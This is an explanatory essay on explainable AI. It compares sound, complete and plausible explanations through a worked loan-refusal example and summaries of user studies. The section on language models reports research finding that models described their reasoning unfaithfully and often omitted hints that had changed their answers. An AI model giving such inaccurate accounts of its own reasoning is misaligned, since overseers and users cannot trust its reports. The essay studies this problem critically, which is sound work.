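The two-reason letter covers 36 of the 74 points the applicant gained or lost, or 49 percent. The four largest effects (debt, missed payments, income and early repayment) cover 57 points, or 77 percent, so a four-reason letter looks much better.

Yet both letters leave out the 7 points for recent credit applications, so they may omit the applicant's easiest route to a loan. Clearing the missed payments would raise the score from 30 to 44. Clearing the recent applications as well would raise it to 51, just over the pass mark. Someone with the two-reason letter would probably try to make up the last six points by paying off debt, which could take a lot of money, when not applying for credit for a while might have been enough.

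A letter listing the four largest *minuses* would include the recent applications, although it would cover only 52 points, or 70 percent. It would be more useful to this applicant, because knowing that income added 12 points doesn't help anyone decide what to change. But it would leave out everything in the applicant's favour. The share of points a letter covers doesn't show whether it includes the ones the reader needs.

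### How LIME balances fit and length

LIME, the method that explains one output by fitting a weighted sum to the model's behaviour on similar cases, simplifies in both ways at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wrote its goal as a formula:

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ L(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *f* is the real model and *x* is the case to explain. *G* is a family of explanations that people can read, such as weighted sums or small trees, and *g* is one member of it. L measures how badly *g* matches *f* on cases near *x*, and π*ₓ* defines what counts as near. Ω measures how complicated *g* is. "Argmin" means choosing the *g* that makes the total of L and Ω as small as possible. The user sees the result, ξ(*x*), as the explanation.

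For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues calculate the misfit like this:

L(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) = Σ π*ₓ*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Each *z* is an altered version of the case, and *z*′ is that version in a form people can follow, such as a list of which words an email contains. The formula squares the gap between the model's output and the explanation's, so that large errors count most, and multiplies the result by a weight for closeness to the original case. The weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. The weight is 1 when the altered version is identical to the original, about 0.37 at a distance of σ, and about 0.02 at twice that distance.

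Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit, *K*, on the number of features in an explanation. The penalty for complexity, Ω, is zero for any explanation within the limit and infinite for any explanation beyond it. If *K* is 2, an explanation with three features ranks below every explanation with two, even if it fits much better. Finding the best *K* features exactly would take too long, so LIME uses the lasso, a statistical shortcut, to pick them and then fits their weights. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that *K* could be as large as the user can handle, but they used a constant value and left other choices to later research.

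*K* therefore limits completeness, while using a weighted sum limits soundness. If the model behaves irregularly even close to *x*, no weighted sum will describe it well, and a larger *K* may not help. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and propose estimating how well the explanation fits the altered cases. Showing users that estimate would at least warn them when the explanation is poor.

A list of separate features also loses the relations between them. In a pilot study, Schuessler and Weiß (2019, *Minimalistic Explanations*) showed 20 researchers photographs of everyday objects, cut down to the regions that LIME or a human volunteer had picked as decisive. The researchers identified the object 76 percent of the time when the original label was right, and 19 percent when it was wrong. So a very short explanation can keep the essentials. But the volunteers often circled overlapping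 regions because the arrangement mattered to them. One mistook a bottle opener for a key and circled nearly the whole object to explain why, a reason that a set of separate regions can't express. Similarly, if missed payments lowered a person's score more when they had large debts, a list with one number per feature wouldn't show it.

### Four ways to explain a playlist

The best-known experiment comparing partial and false explanations suggested that partial ones do more harm. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender and explained it to 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science.

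Each participant named five artists. The recommender searched the listening histories of about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm for the 15 users whose taste was most similar, and took 20 more artists from them. It then used 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like, based on features such as tempo, energy and loudness. Participants listened to up to eight of the songs, with explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the computer had chosen it.

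There were four versions of the explanations:

| Version | Explanation of the song | Similar listeners shown | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Confidence score and overview of the process |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | Confidence score |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real trees | 5 | None |
| Complete but unsound | A tree with only one feature | 15 | Confidence score and overview of the process |

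Everyone also got a full list of the features the recommender could use. Miller says the researchers made the recommendations less correct for some groups, but the recommender worked the same way for everyone and only the explanations differed.

People who saw the fullest version had three of the four best mental models, and most people who saw the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium one to work best. They scored each mental model on a scale from 0 to 10 by counting the correct things a person said about the recommender and subtracting the incorrect ones. The best score was 8.4.

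More complete explanations also seemed to help people with details. The two groups given the most complete explanations mentioned an average of 5.5 correct features and 4.6 incorrect ones, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the others. The overview was useful to those who consulted it, but hardly anyone took an interest in the confidence score.

Explanations that were sound but incomplete did little good. People who saw the real trees but not much else had some of the worst mental models. The trees were hard to read, and the two groups that saw them showed more than twice as many signs of confusion as the other two. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the trees drew people's attention away from the rest of the explanation. One participant kept going back through the sheets for earlier songs, looking for a pattern.

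Readers of the unsound version had the second-best mental models on average and were the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort, but they also gave the three lowest trust scores. One complained, "It says loudness again", and couldn't see why the computer would ignore energy and everything else. That reader was right to be suspicious, but people in this group also wrongly rated their explanations as incomplete. They don't seem to have judged soundness and completeness separately, so a false statement in one part of an explanation may make readers distrust the rest.

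Each group had four or five people, so one unusually keen participant could change a group's results, and Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative. The scoring may also have lowered the medium group's results. The researchers marked it as an error to say that the computer followed a single path through one tree, but this group was shown a single tree, so participants could lose points for believing the explanation. That is a real drawback of an unsound explanation, but it isn't evidence that a moderate amount of information is hard to learn from.

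The study's results suggest that people learn most from explanations that are both sound and complete, and that those who have time can cope with more than designers expect. People usually cite the study as showing that completeness matters more than soundness, but its design can't establish that. The researchers varied soundness only in the part about songs, and completeness mainly in the part about artists and in the overview. They also had no group whose explanation was both unsound and incomplete.

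A larger experiment supports the last point. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people an internet radio station that they could adjust to their taste. Half got an extra 15 minutes of teaching on how it chose songs. They scored higher than the others on a test of how the station worked, both immediately and five days later. However, a researcher taught them in person, and people may learn less from reading a page alone.

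### Sound, complete and not overwhelming

Some of the same researchers turned these findings into three principles in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015): be sound, be complete, "but don't overwhelm". Soundness means that a designer should never describe a model as less complex than it is, for example by presenting a neural network as a decision tree. Presenting a model with 10,000 features as if it used only the ten most informative ones would make the explanation incomplete.

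For a large model, nobody can follow all three. The researchers prefer to change the model, either by picking a type that needs little simplification or by cutting the number of features before training, as they did for EluciDebug, an experimental email sorter. COGAM used the same approach, keeping its charts simple by training a model with straighter curves.

When the model has to stay complicated, the designer must decide whether to sacrifice soundness or completeness. The 2013 paper recommends reducing soundness if users don't think the full explanation is worth reading. That may be reasonable for music, where a wrong idea about the recommender does a listener very little harm. It is poor advice for a lender, because an applicant might spend a year paying off debt to satisfy a rule the model doesn't follow. An incomplete letter can mislead too, but the lender can reduce that danger by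 adding that other factors counted, while a false reason has no equally simple fix.

Nobody seems to have repeated the four-version experiment with a larger group, but newer work has examined parts of the question. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds mixed results on trust. In some studies even incorrect explanations raised people's trust, while in others nonsensical explanations lowered it. Few of these studies measured understanding. The experiments mostly compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones, so they provide little evidence about the mild unsoundness that comes from simplifying. They also relied on images, where people can often see the right answer for themselves, as they can't with a credit score.

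*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) shows what people may do when a simple account turns out to be wrong. Participants practised predicting what an algorithm would do with social media posts. More than 50 described starting with a short idea of how it worked and adding features after a practice question proved them wrong. Most of those who ended up with longer mental models listed the features but not how they combined. One thought the algorithm's decision had "something to do with" views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. An idea that vague is hard to disprove but of little use for prediction. An applicant who learned from a second refusal that the debt rule was false might similarly end up believing only that the lender looks at debt "and other things".

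### When more detail backfires

The case for fuller explanations is weaker when the outcome measured is trust. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course whose classmates had graded their essays. A statistical procedure adjusted each grade for graders who were unusually harsh, lenient or unreliable. One group saw only their final grade. A second also got a short paragraph on how the adjustment worked, and a third got that paragraph plus the original grades and how they had changed.

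Everyone had graded their own essay too, so Kizilcec could tell whose result was disappointing, meaning more than two points below their own grade. These are the average trust ratings, from 0 to 6:

| What people saw | Disappointing grade | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and how the adjustment worked | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of that and the original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

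People with disappointing grades trusted the system less than everyone else, except when they got the medium amount of information. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency.

The groups were small, though, and the third version added a different kind of information. The paragraph presented the procedure as a correction for bias, which sounds fair, while the original grades gave a disappointed student specific numbers to argue with. Kizilcec suggests that the grades may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the bad result. If they drew attention back to the result, the problem was what the extra details were about, and a longer account of the procedure might have done no harm. It's also not clear that the higher trust was deserved, since the study didn't test whether people could tell a fair grade from an unfair one.

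The right amount of detail probably also depends on the reader. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that experts tended to value technical detail and signs of a model's reliability, while novices responded better to stories and examples. This study also relied on people's own reports of their trust.

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, studied how trust affects what people do. Seven clinicians without specialist training in balance disorders used a computer system to diagnose up to eight fictional patients each. The researchers had written all the diagnoses in advance and made half of them wrong. Four clinicians saw a list of everything that supposedly supported each diagnosis, including the patient's history and symptoms. The other three saw only the examination results.

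| | Full list | Examination results only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Rejected a correct diagnosis | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Made the right decision overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

Both groups were right a little more than half the time, but clinicians who saw the full list tended to accept wrong advice, while those who saw the short one more often rejected good advice. There were only seven clinicians, and three of them accepted every diagnosis they saw. Two of those three were in the full-list group, so the difference could easily come from who was in which group.

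In their comments, clinicians who saw the short list assumed that the system had ignored everything the list left out. "It only says exams, so it does lower my confidence," one said. Any incomplete explanation can mislead in this way, including the lender's. An applicant who reads only about debt and missed payments may conclude that the lender never looked at their income, which in fact earned them 12 points.

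The clinicians also wanted to know which signs pointed *against* a diagnosis, what the alternatives were, and how much each fact counted. Neither list contained this information. Even the full list was therefore one-sided, which may partly explain why it was so persuasive. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), a later study of clinical systems, compared four types of explanation and found that explanations in general could lead to over-reliance.

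*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) offers newer evidence that the missing counterarguments matter. The study compared several ways of presenting a language model's answer: the solution alone, a summary of the model's written reasoning, the full reasoning, and a list of points for and against. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong answers and grouped the results by how well people knew the problem. People who knew the answer immediately did very well with only a summary. Those who thought they might be able to solve the problem did best, and were least likely to accept wrong answers, with the points for and against. Even people with no idea how to solve it did better with any of the explanations than with the solution alone.

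A person who can check the answer loses little from a short summary. Someone who can't check it needs to see its weaknesses, which an ordinary summary is likely to leave out. The lender would therefore need to include the points on both sides, even in a brief letter.

### Why a simple explanation is convincing

People may not notice what a short explanation has lost, because they tend to find simple explanations more believable. In one experiment, people preferred pregnancy to three separate causes as the explanation for a woman's symptoms. This doesn't prove that they preferred it for its simplicity, since one common condition may well be more probable than three at once. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, separated the effects of simplicity and probability by inventing diseases and controlling how common they were.

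Students read about an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96 percent preferred the single disease as the explanation.

Lombrozo then told 144 other students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. An alien's chance of having the single disease was 50/750, or about 7 percent, and its chance of having both of the others was (610/750) × (620/750), or about 67 percent. Over a third of the students who saw these numbers still found the single disease a more satisfying explanation, although it was about a tenth as likely. Across all the versions, students behaved as if the simpler explanation started out about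 four times as likely as the alternative.

This preference has limits. In a further experiment, people chose the more complicated explanation when Lombrozo made it completely clear that it was more probable. The preference also depends on how the causes and effects are related. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (2019) reports a study of 544 adults in which the preference was strongest when one cause competed with two causes of two separate effects, as with Treda. It was modest when the two causes worked together to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement.

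A loan refusal is closer to the case where the preference was modest, because several features combine to produce one score. The music listeners may have been unpersuaded by the one-feature explanation because loudness alone doesn't account for anyone's taste in music, whereas a single disease accounts for everything wrong with Treda. Debt is more plausible as the sole reason for refusing a loan, so applicants may be less suspicious of the debt rule than the listeners were of the loudness explanation.

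### Answering a narrower question

A lender can also shorten an explanation by answering a narrower question. Suppose our applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me and not my brother?" The brother scored 51, and his points differ from the applicant's only because he has no missed payments or recent credit applications. The lender can answer with two reasons, missed payments (14 points) and recent applications (7 points). These account for the whole 21-point difference, whereas the two largest reasons in the original letter covered less than half of the applicant's total.

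Like most everyday explanations, this one is *contrastive*. Researchers call the alternative the person has in mind, here the brother's loan, the *foil*. The explanation can leave out whatever applies equally to both cases, which makes it shorter without making it false.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested simpler explanations of software agents that choose actions according to their goals, beliefs and ranked preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of that step has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. If someone asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card instead, the answer needs only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

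Winikoff generated 1,000 random plans to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length, no matter how long the full one was.

People didn't always prefer shorter explanations. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. They preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation in two of the six situations and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. But people who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more, with median ratings of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5, compared with roughly 3 to 3.2 for people who received full ones. In two situations, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system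 had acted correctly than people who received none.

These results don't show that people understood the agents better, because Winikoff measured understanding only by asking people about it. Even on that question, contrastive explanations did better in just one situation. The agents also followed plans that programmers had written, whereas in a learned model with thousands of interacting features, the difference between two cases may be almost as complicated as either case alone.

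The method also depends on choosing the right foil. In one pancake situation, the contrastive explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that was true in both cases. People preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suspects that most had never thought of tossing the pancake. A lender that compared every applicant with its typical successful customer could make the same mistake. Winikoff advises letting the person asking name the alternative.

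Counterfactual explanations can also lose information when they are shortened. "You would have got the loan if you had lost 2 points for debt" gives only one value that would have changed the decision. The lender could instead give the whole range that would have worked, from 0 to 2 points, which takes only a few more words and shows where the model's decision changes. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations with ranges improved people's understanding of the model and their trust in it, compared with no explanation, while explanations with single values had no significant effect on either.

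## Should an explanation agree with what people already believe?

Applicants readily accept that debt lowered their score, because they expect it to, but they are much less likely to accept losing nine points for repaying a loan early. The lender then has to decide what to do about a reason that is true of its model but looks wrong to almost everyone who reads it.

There is a good case for explanations that fit what people already think. An explanation in familiar terms is easier to follow, and people who know a subject can use that knowledge to catch a model's mistakes, as the researchers did with the rule about asthma. Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that a model learns only from its training data, whereas people can draw on everything else they have learned.

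### Factors that mean something

The model behind *Sibyl*, the tool for child-welfare screeners, was a weighted sum, one of the simplest kinds of learned model. It used up to 461 features of a case to estimate how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home within two years, and gave a risk score from 1 to 20.

That simplicity didn't help when people couldn't see how a factor related to risk. One participant noticed that two parents' missing dates of birth had substantially lowered a child's score, "which I can't imagine is protective". One possible reason is that an agency holds fuller records on families it has dealt with often, so families with gaps in their records tend to have had fewer past problems. Nothing on the screen explained this.

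The child's age caused a similar problem. The model used age as a number and also as a set of yes-or-no features, such as whether the child was under one, so an age band could have a large effect while the numeric age had almost none. The designers added these effects together and showed a single line for age. They also replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings". Both changes made the explanation more intuitive without making it less sound.

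When the designers asked 13 screeners what had made them trust the score more or less in each case, the most common reason for trusting it was that it matched their own judgement. In an earlier session without explanations, screeners had tended to disregard scores they disagreed with. They had also shown almost no interest in how the model worked and mainly wanted information about the child. A believable account of the child's situation might therefore have satisfied them even if it had misdescribed the model. The study used artificial case data, so the designers couldn't check whether trusting the score led to good decisions.

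### Making the model behave as expected

If the trouble is in the model, a designer can change the model. One way is a *monotonicity constraint*, which allows a feature to push the output in only one direction. If the lender wants income never to count against anyone, then for any two incomes *a* ≤ *b* the model *f* must satisfy:

*f*(*a*, everything else) ≤ *f*(*b*, everything else)

Under a monotonicity constraint on income, an applicant who earns more and is otherwise identical never gets a lower score. The constraint sets the direction of the effect but not its size. In a decision tree, the training procedure can reject any split on income that would give higher earners a lower score, and then keep later splits from reversing that order.

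Selbst and Barocas describe a real American credit-scoring system, documented by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor in 1980, that had no such constraint on how long applicants had lived at their address:

| Time at current address | Points |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | 39 |

Someone who stayed put would lose points and not get back to 39 for seven and a half years. Suppose the lender had required that points never fall as time passes, and had kept the first three groups as close as possible to their old points, measured by squared error. If those groups were the same size, all three would get the average, 32. The newest arrivals would lose 7 points, and the other two groups would gain 2 and 5.

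Whether this makes the model less accurate depends on why the points fell. If people who had just moved really did repay more reliably, the new scores would be less accurate. If the pattern was an accident of a small sample, they would probably be more accurate, because the constraint stops the model from fitting it. In 2016, Maya Gupta and colleagues at Google reported that models with monotonicity constraints could match the best available accuracy on real problems with up to 16 features.

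Accuracy on past records can also be a poor guide to whether making a model agree with people's beliefs makes it worse. In the hospital records, patients with asthma did die less often, so a constraint that asthma can never lower predicted risk would make a model less accurate on those records but safer to use. The model still couldn't learn how dangerous asthma is without intensive care, because the records don't contain that information. It would probably treat asthma as having no effect.

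The lender could similarly require that early repayment never lower a score. A negative number fits the training data best, so the closest the model could get is zero, which would have much the same result as removing the feature.

### Reasons that people can follow but can't make sense of

Constraints only work when people know which direction to expect, but machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns nobody expected. Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too numerous and interdependent for anyone to follow, and *nonintuitive* if people can follow its rules but can't see why those rules should hold. A shorter list or a simpler model helps with the first problem but may not help with the second.

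Early repayment is a mild case, since it makes sense once someone mentions the interest the lender loses. Selbst and Barocas also discuss a harder case, in which a company found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The company's chief analytics officer suggested that installing a browser shows someone makes informed choices. That may be true, but people can invent an explanation like this for almost any pattern.

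The inventors of LIME used it to show that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas both remembered this example while writing their article, but they disagreed about which animal was in the snow until they looked it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

Intuition worked well for the asthma rule because people know that asthma affects breathing. If the model had linked skin cancer to the risk of dying from pneumonia, even a doctor might not have known whether to trust the link. Selbst and Barocas find that computer scientists tend to keep strange relationships unless they are obviously wrong, while some legal scholars would exclude them unless someone can explain them. The first approach may keep errors, and the second may throw away real discoveries.

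They propose documenting how a model was developed, including what its builders wanted it to predict and which alternatives they rejected. This would help the lender's applicant, who can't tell from a list of points whether the lender wants to maximise profit or avoid unpaid loans. Lenders with these different aims may treat the same customer differently.

### Omit it, state it or remove it

The lender could leave early repayment out of the letter, include it, or remove it from the model. Suppose the applicant adds up the points in the letter and then clears the missed payments, which cost 14 points. This is what happens in each case:

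| What the lender does | Score the applicant works out | Real score | Score the applicant expects after clearing missed payments | Real score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits early repayment from the letter | 39 | 30 | 53 | 44 |
| States it in the letter | 30 | 30 | 44 | 44 |
| Removes it from the model | 39 | 39 | 53 | 53 |

Omitting the line gives the applicant false hope. They clear the missed payments, expect to pass the 50-point mark, and get a second refusal.

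Stating it avoids this, but the letter should also mention the lost interest if the lender's records confirm that that was the reason for the penalty. American credit rules, as Selbst and Barocas described them in 2018, required less. The lender had to give reasons that were factors it had actually scored, but did not have to explain how or why a factor had counted against the applicant.

Removing early repayment from the model makes the shorter letter true. The lender may then predict its profits less accurately, and part of the penalty may remain. If the lender retrains the model, another feature that tends to accompany early repayment, such as high savings, could take over some of the effect. The table assumes that nothing else changes.

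If the lender thinks the penalty is unfair or a mistake, it should change the model. If it wants to keep the penalty, the explanation should mention it. Readers will probably find an explanation more convincing if it leaves the penalty out, but that doesn't make it a better explanation.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers must measure an explanation's plausibility separately from its *faithfulness*, which is close to soundness. According to the paper, people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

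Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They suggest this may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge will believe the account. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because a persuasive explanation benefits whoever gives it, whether or not the model was right.

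Jacovi and Goldberg accept imperfect explanations, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and for which cases. Researchers still have little excuse for hiding a known nine-point penalty.

### What people do when they disagree

A surprising explanation can only help people who read it, and Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that people spend much less time on explanations when they already agree with the AI's suggestion. They analysed data from 283 people who each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made their own choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, and others also saw which features had mattered, shown as highlights in a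 table, a bar chart or a text.

People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the participants who saw it didn't comply. In all of those cases, the AI's suggestion matched the participant's first choice. This is worrying because explanations may not expose a model that is right for bad reasons or one that shares the user's mistake.

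When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their minds 43 percent of the time. They switched in 48 percent of cases where the AI was right and 34 percent where it was wrong, so they could sometimes tell the difference. But people with no experience of AI who read a text explanation switched in 77 percent of cases when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. For people who had used AI before, the figures were 51 and 37 percent. The text seems to have persuaded newcomers without helping them judge whether the AI was right.

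It is less clear that text is more persuasive than other formats, because the researchers tested text and bar charts in a second round, with a different AI system from the one used for the highlights and the suggestions without explanations. In the first round, they chose the AI's answers in advance and then worked out which features fitted them. Those highlights could be plausible, but there was no real model for them to describe.

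For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) listened to 26 people think aloud while working with an AI. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with the AI's predictions, half with feature attributions from LIME and half with two similar past cases, each shown with the AI's prediction and the correct answer.

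People overruled the AI for three kinds of reasons. Some had a strong feeling about the answer itself, such as one participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the AI. Others disagreed with how much weight the AI gave a feature. Still others saw signs that the AI was unreliable, such as its being wrong about both similar cases.

These are the shares of correct answers:

| | Income | Profession |
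|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61% | 60% |
| With feature attributions | 61% | 64% |
| With similar cases | 71% | 71% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The attributions did the most harm when the AI was wrong and the person had answered correctly without it. Across both tasks, people shown attributions kept their correct answer in only 13 of 31 of these instances, compared with 24 of 38 for people shown similar cases. Some people said they had no strong feeling about the answer and deferred to the AI. On the profession task, four of the ten mistaken changes came from people who disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

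Disagreeing with an explanation also led people away from correct answers. In six of 95 instances where the person and the AI had both been right, the person switched to the wrong answer after seeing an attribution, mostly because something in it looked wrong to them. Nobody did this after seeing similar cases.

Similar cases may have worked better because they let people use what they already knew without having to judge whether, say, age deserved a weight of 0.2. They also included the correct answers, which the attributions didn't, so they gave people new evidence about the question as well as an explanation of the AI. The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning, so its results may not show how a loan applicant would react.

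Explanations can also change what people believe about the world. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied this in two experiments. In the first, laypeople decided whether to invest in borrowers, and in the second, property experts estimated asking prices for German apartments. Each investor saw ten characteristics of every borrower. Investors judged one set of borrowers before getting any help and again at the end. In between, they judged 20 others, and for these some investors saw predictions with explanations. This let the researchers see whether an explanation still affected people's judgement after it was no longer shown.

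An earlier version of *Expl(AI)ned* reports that people shifted the weight they gave each piece of information towards the weights in the explanations. Their beliefs about which information mattered changed unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for an existing belief more readily than evidence against it. For example, someone who already thinks savings matter might become surer after seeing a large bar for savings but hardly change their mind after seeing a small one.

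An explanation that agrees with a mistaken belief may strengthen it, and one that contradicts the belief may not correct it. Prior beliefs also make user studies harder to interpret, because participants may predict a model's output from what they already know about credit or housing rather than from the explanation. Some researchers therefore hide the feature names.

### Greying out the odd reasons

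A designer could keep the whole explanation but draw attention to the parts that people find sensible. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Selective Explanations* with an AI that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. LIME highlighted the ten words that counted most towards each judgement, which often included words like "this" and "to". The researchers asked people which words seemed relevant, trained a small model to predict their answers for new reviews, and greyed out the highlighted words that people were predicted to find irrelevant.

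The second experiment, with 161 people, used relevance ratings from participants in the first. Among those who judged randomly chosen reviews, greying out words raised accuracy from 74.6 to 81.8 percent. It also cut over-reliance, with people accepting 31.5 percent of the AI's wrong answers instead of 44.4 percent.

That is a large improvement, but the researchers found no significant gain in accuracy in their first experiment, with 118 people, or when they reused the same 20 reviews in the second. They attribute this to the choice of reviews, since two of the 20 accounted for many of the mistakes. The filter was also unreliable when people had to list relevant words themselves. People listed mostly positive words, and the small model then sometimes greyed out "best" and "like".

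Where greying out helped, it seems to have added human knowledge. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9 to 43.5 percent. The filter used no information about the AI's reasoning. It was based on people's sense of which words reveal a reviewer's opinion, which most adults can judge well. Few applicants know which features predict a lender's profits, so a similar filter on the loan letter would probably grey out early repayment.

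In both experiments, participants who saw the greyed-out version also said they understood the AI better. But the AI had used the grey words, and people who paid less attention to them may have learned less about how it worked. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme version of this problem, in which a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every explanation would be false.

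Lai and colleagues recognise the danger. They greyed words out instead of deleting them because deletion would lose information about how the AI works. Where faithfulness is critical, they suggest leaving the original explanation intact and adding highlights. They also propose selecting reasons by other standards. Someone looking for faults in a model should see the surprising reasons first, and someone refused a loan should see the ones they can change. By those standards, early repayment would rank near the top for the lender's staff and near the bottom for the applicant, who can't undo it. The lender would still need to keep it on the applicant's list, because the points don't add up without it.

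### When a language model explains its own answer

When a language model writes the lender's letter, someone can check it against the table of points, but there is no such table for checking a language model's explanation of its own answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that training a system to produce explanations like those people write may make its explanations plausible but does not guarantee that they are faithful.

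*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, shows how much an intuitive explanation can differ from what a model actually does. Researchers traced the computation inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation is intuitive because schools teach addition that way, and it would help a child check the sum, but it doesn't describe how the model got its answer.

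Another Anthropic study from the same year, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25 percent of these cases, and the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in about 39 percent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it included it.

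Newer models may have different rates, and failing to mention a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But a reader who saw only the text could not have noticed the omission. The researchers found it by changing the input and seeing how the answer changed. One could check the lender's letter the same way. Asking the model a follow-up question may clear up a misreading, but the reply is another account that needs checking.

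A believable explanation can still be useful to people who want to know whether an answer is right, because a correct derivation is worth reading regardless of its source. But someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan needs to know what the model did, and the fact that an explanation sounds sensible is no evidence that it describes this accurately.

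## Does letting people explore or correct a model help them understand it?

An applicant who doubts the lender's letter could check it by changing the inputs and watching the score. Suppose the lender put its model on a web page with a control for each of the eight features. The controls start at the applicant's details, which give a score of 30. The applicant sets missed payments to zero and the score rises to 44. They restore the missed payments, remove the recent credit applications instead, and get 37. They now know that missed payments lowered their score by 14 points and recent applications by 7, and can predict that clearing both would raise it to 51.

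The applicant worked out this rule themselves by changing one input, keeping the rest the same and seeing how much the output changed. Researchers call this what-if exploration.

### What a person misses by changing one thing at a time

The applicant learned so much from two changes because the page showed the score. If it showed only "approved" or "refused", three of the possible changes would all show "refused", since clearing the missed payments gives 44 points, clearing the recent applications gives 37 and removing the early repayment gives 39. Of the four features that count against this applicant, only debt is large enough to change the decision by itself. Someone who tried them one by one would conclude that the lender considers only debt, and would never find out that clearing missed payments and recent applications together was enough.

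Even a visible score can mislead if one feature's effect depends on another. Suppose a different version of the model takes off 21 points for missed payments, recent credit applications, or both. Our applicant still scores 30. Clearing either one alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. The applicant would reasonably conclude that neither feature matters, although clearing both would raise the score to 51 and get them the loan. To discover this, they would have to test features in pairs. Eight features make 28 pairs, and 256 combinations if each feature has just two settings.

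An on-screen control can also make changes that are hard to make in real life. The applicant can lower the debt slider until the score reaches 50. If they then use their savings to pay off the real debt, they lose the 6 points their savings earned, and the lender refuses them again with a score of 44.

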